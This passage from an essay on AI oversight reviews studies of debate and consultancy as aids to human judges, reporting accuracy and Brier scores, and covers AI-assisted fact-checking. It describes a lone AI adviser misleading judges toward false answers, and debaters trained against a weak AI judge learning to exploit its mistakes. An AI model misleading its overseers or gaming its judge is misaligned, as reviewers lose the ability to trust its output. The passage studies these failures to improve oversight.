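Most of these methods end with a person deciding one narrow point, and the 90% success rate in the opening example may be too optimistic. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In 448 debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In another 448 sessions, called *consultancy*, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half of the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

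A confident adviser with no opponent often misled judges. When it argued for a false answer, judges who had started with the right one kept it only 49% of the time. When it argued for the right answer, it corrected 75% of those who had started with the wrong one. The judges did respond to evidence, but not enough to make relying on such an adviser safe.

Consultancy, in which people hear from one adviser, also left them with misleading confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancy.

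Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after each person read one debate, while a single consultant produced no gain. But 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers, and judging by the percentages, the group had only about 92 people.

These rates strongly affect how much a pass should raise the reviewer's trust. Suppose the critic in the opening example still picks the false claim 80% of the time, but the reviewer judges accusations correctly only 70% of the time, whether they are true or false. A pass then raises the chance that the report is clean from 50% to 65%. If she is right 57.6% of the time, a pass raises it to only 56%. She may do better, because checking a version number or opening a source should be easier than judging these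 debates. But a good critic helps little when the dispute comes down to a question she can't answer reliably.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one claim improves judgment of another, a question close to spillover. Some participants read a debate on one aspect of a topic and then judged a different, undebated aspect. The debaters had to argue from a general view of the topic, so a reader who learned which view was right had good reason to apply it elsewhere. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new claim. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the difference amounts to about 7 more correct answers among 89 people and was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). The questions before and after the debate were also different. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether people trusted the undebated claims too much.

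Replacing people with AI judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the same research, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite a study in which debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Other work they cite found that training by debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback, so the effect may depend on how the training is done.

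The form of help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who checked facts in AI outputs with an AI assistant. The assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Similarly, in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, readers of AI explanations caught fewer errors than readers of the source document alone. A critic who sends the reviewer to a doubtful growth rate should therefore show her the source and let her judge the figure herself.

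Jain and colleagues also combined human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence, and got better results than from either alone. This saves human effort where the AI is reliable. But if people review only the cases in which the AI is unsure, they miss its confident mistakes, so an organization would still need to check a random sample of confident cases.
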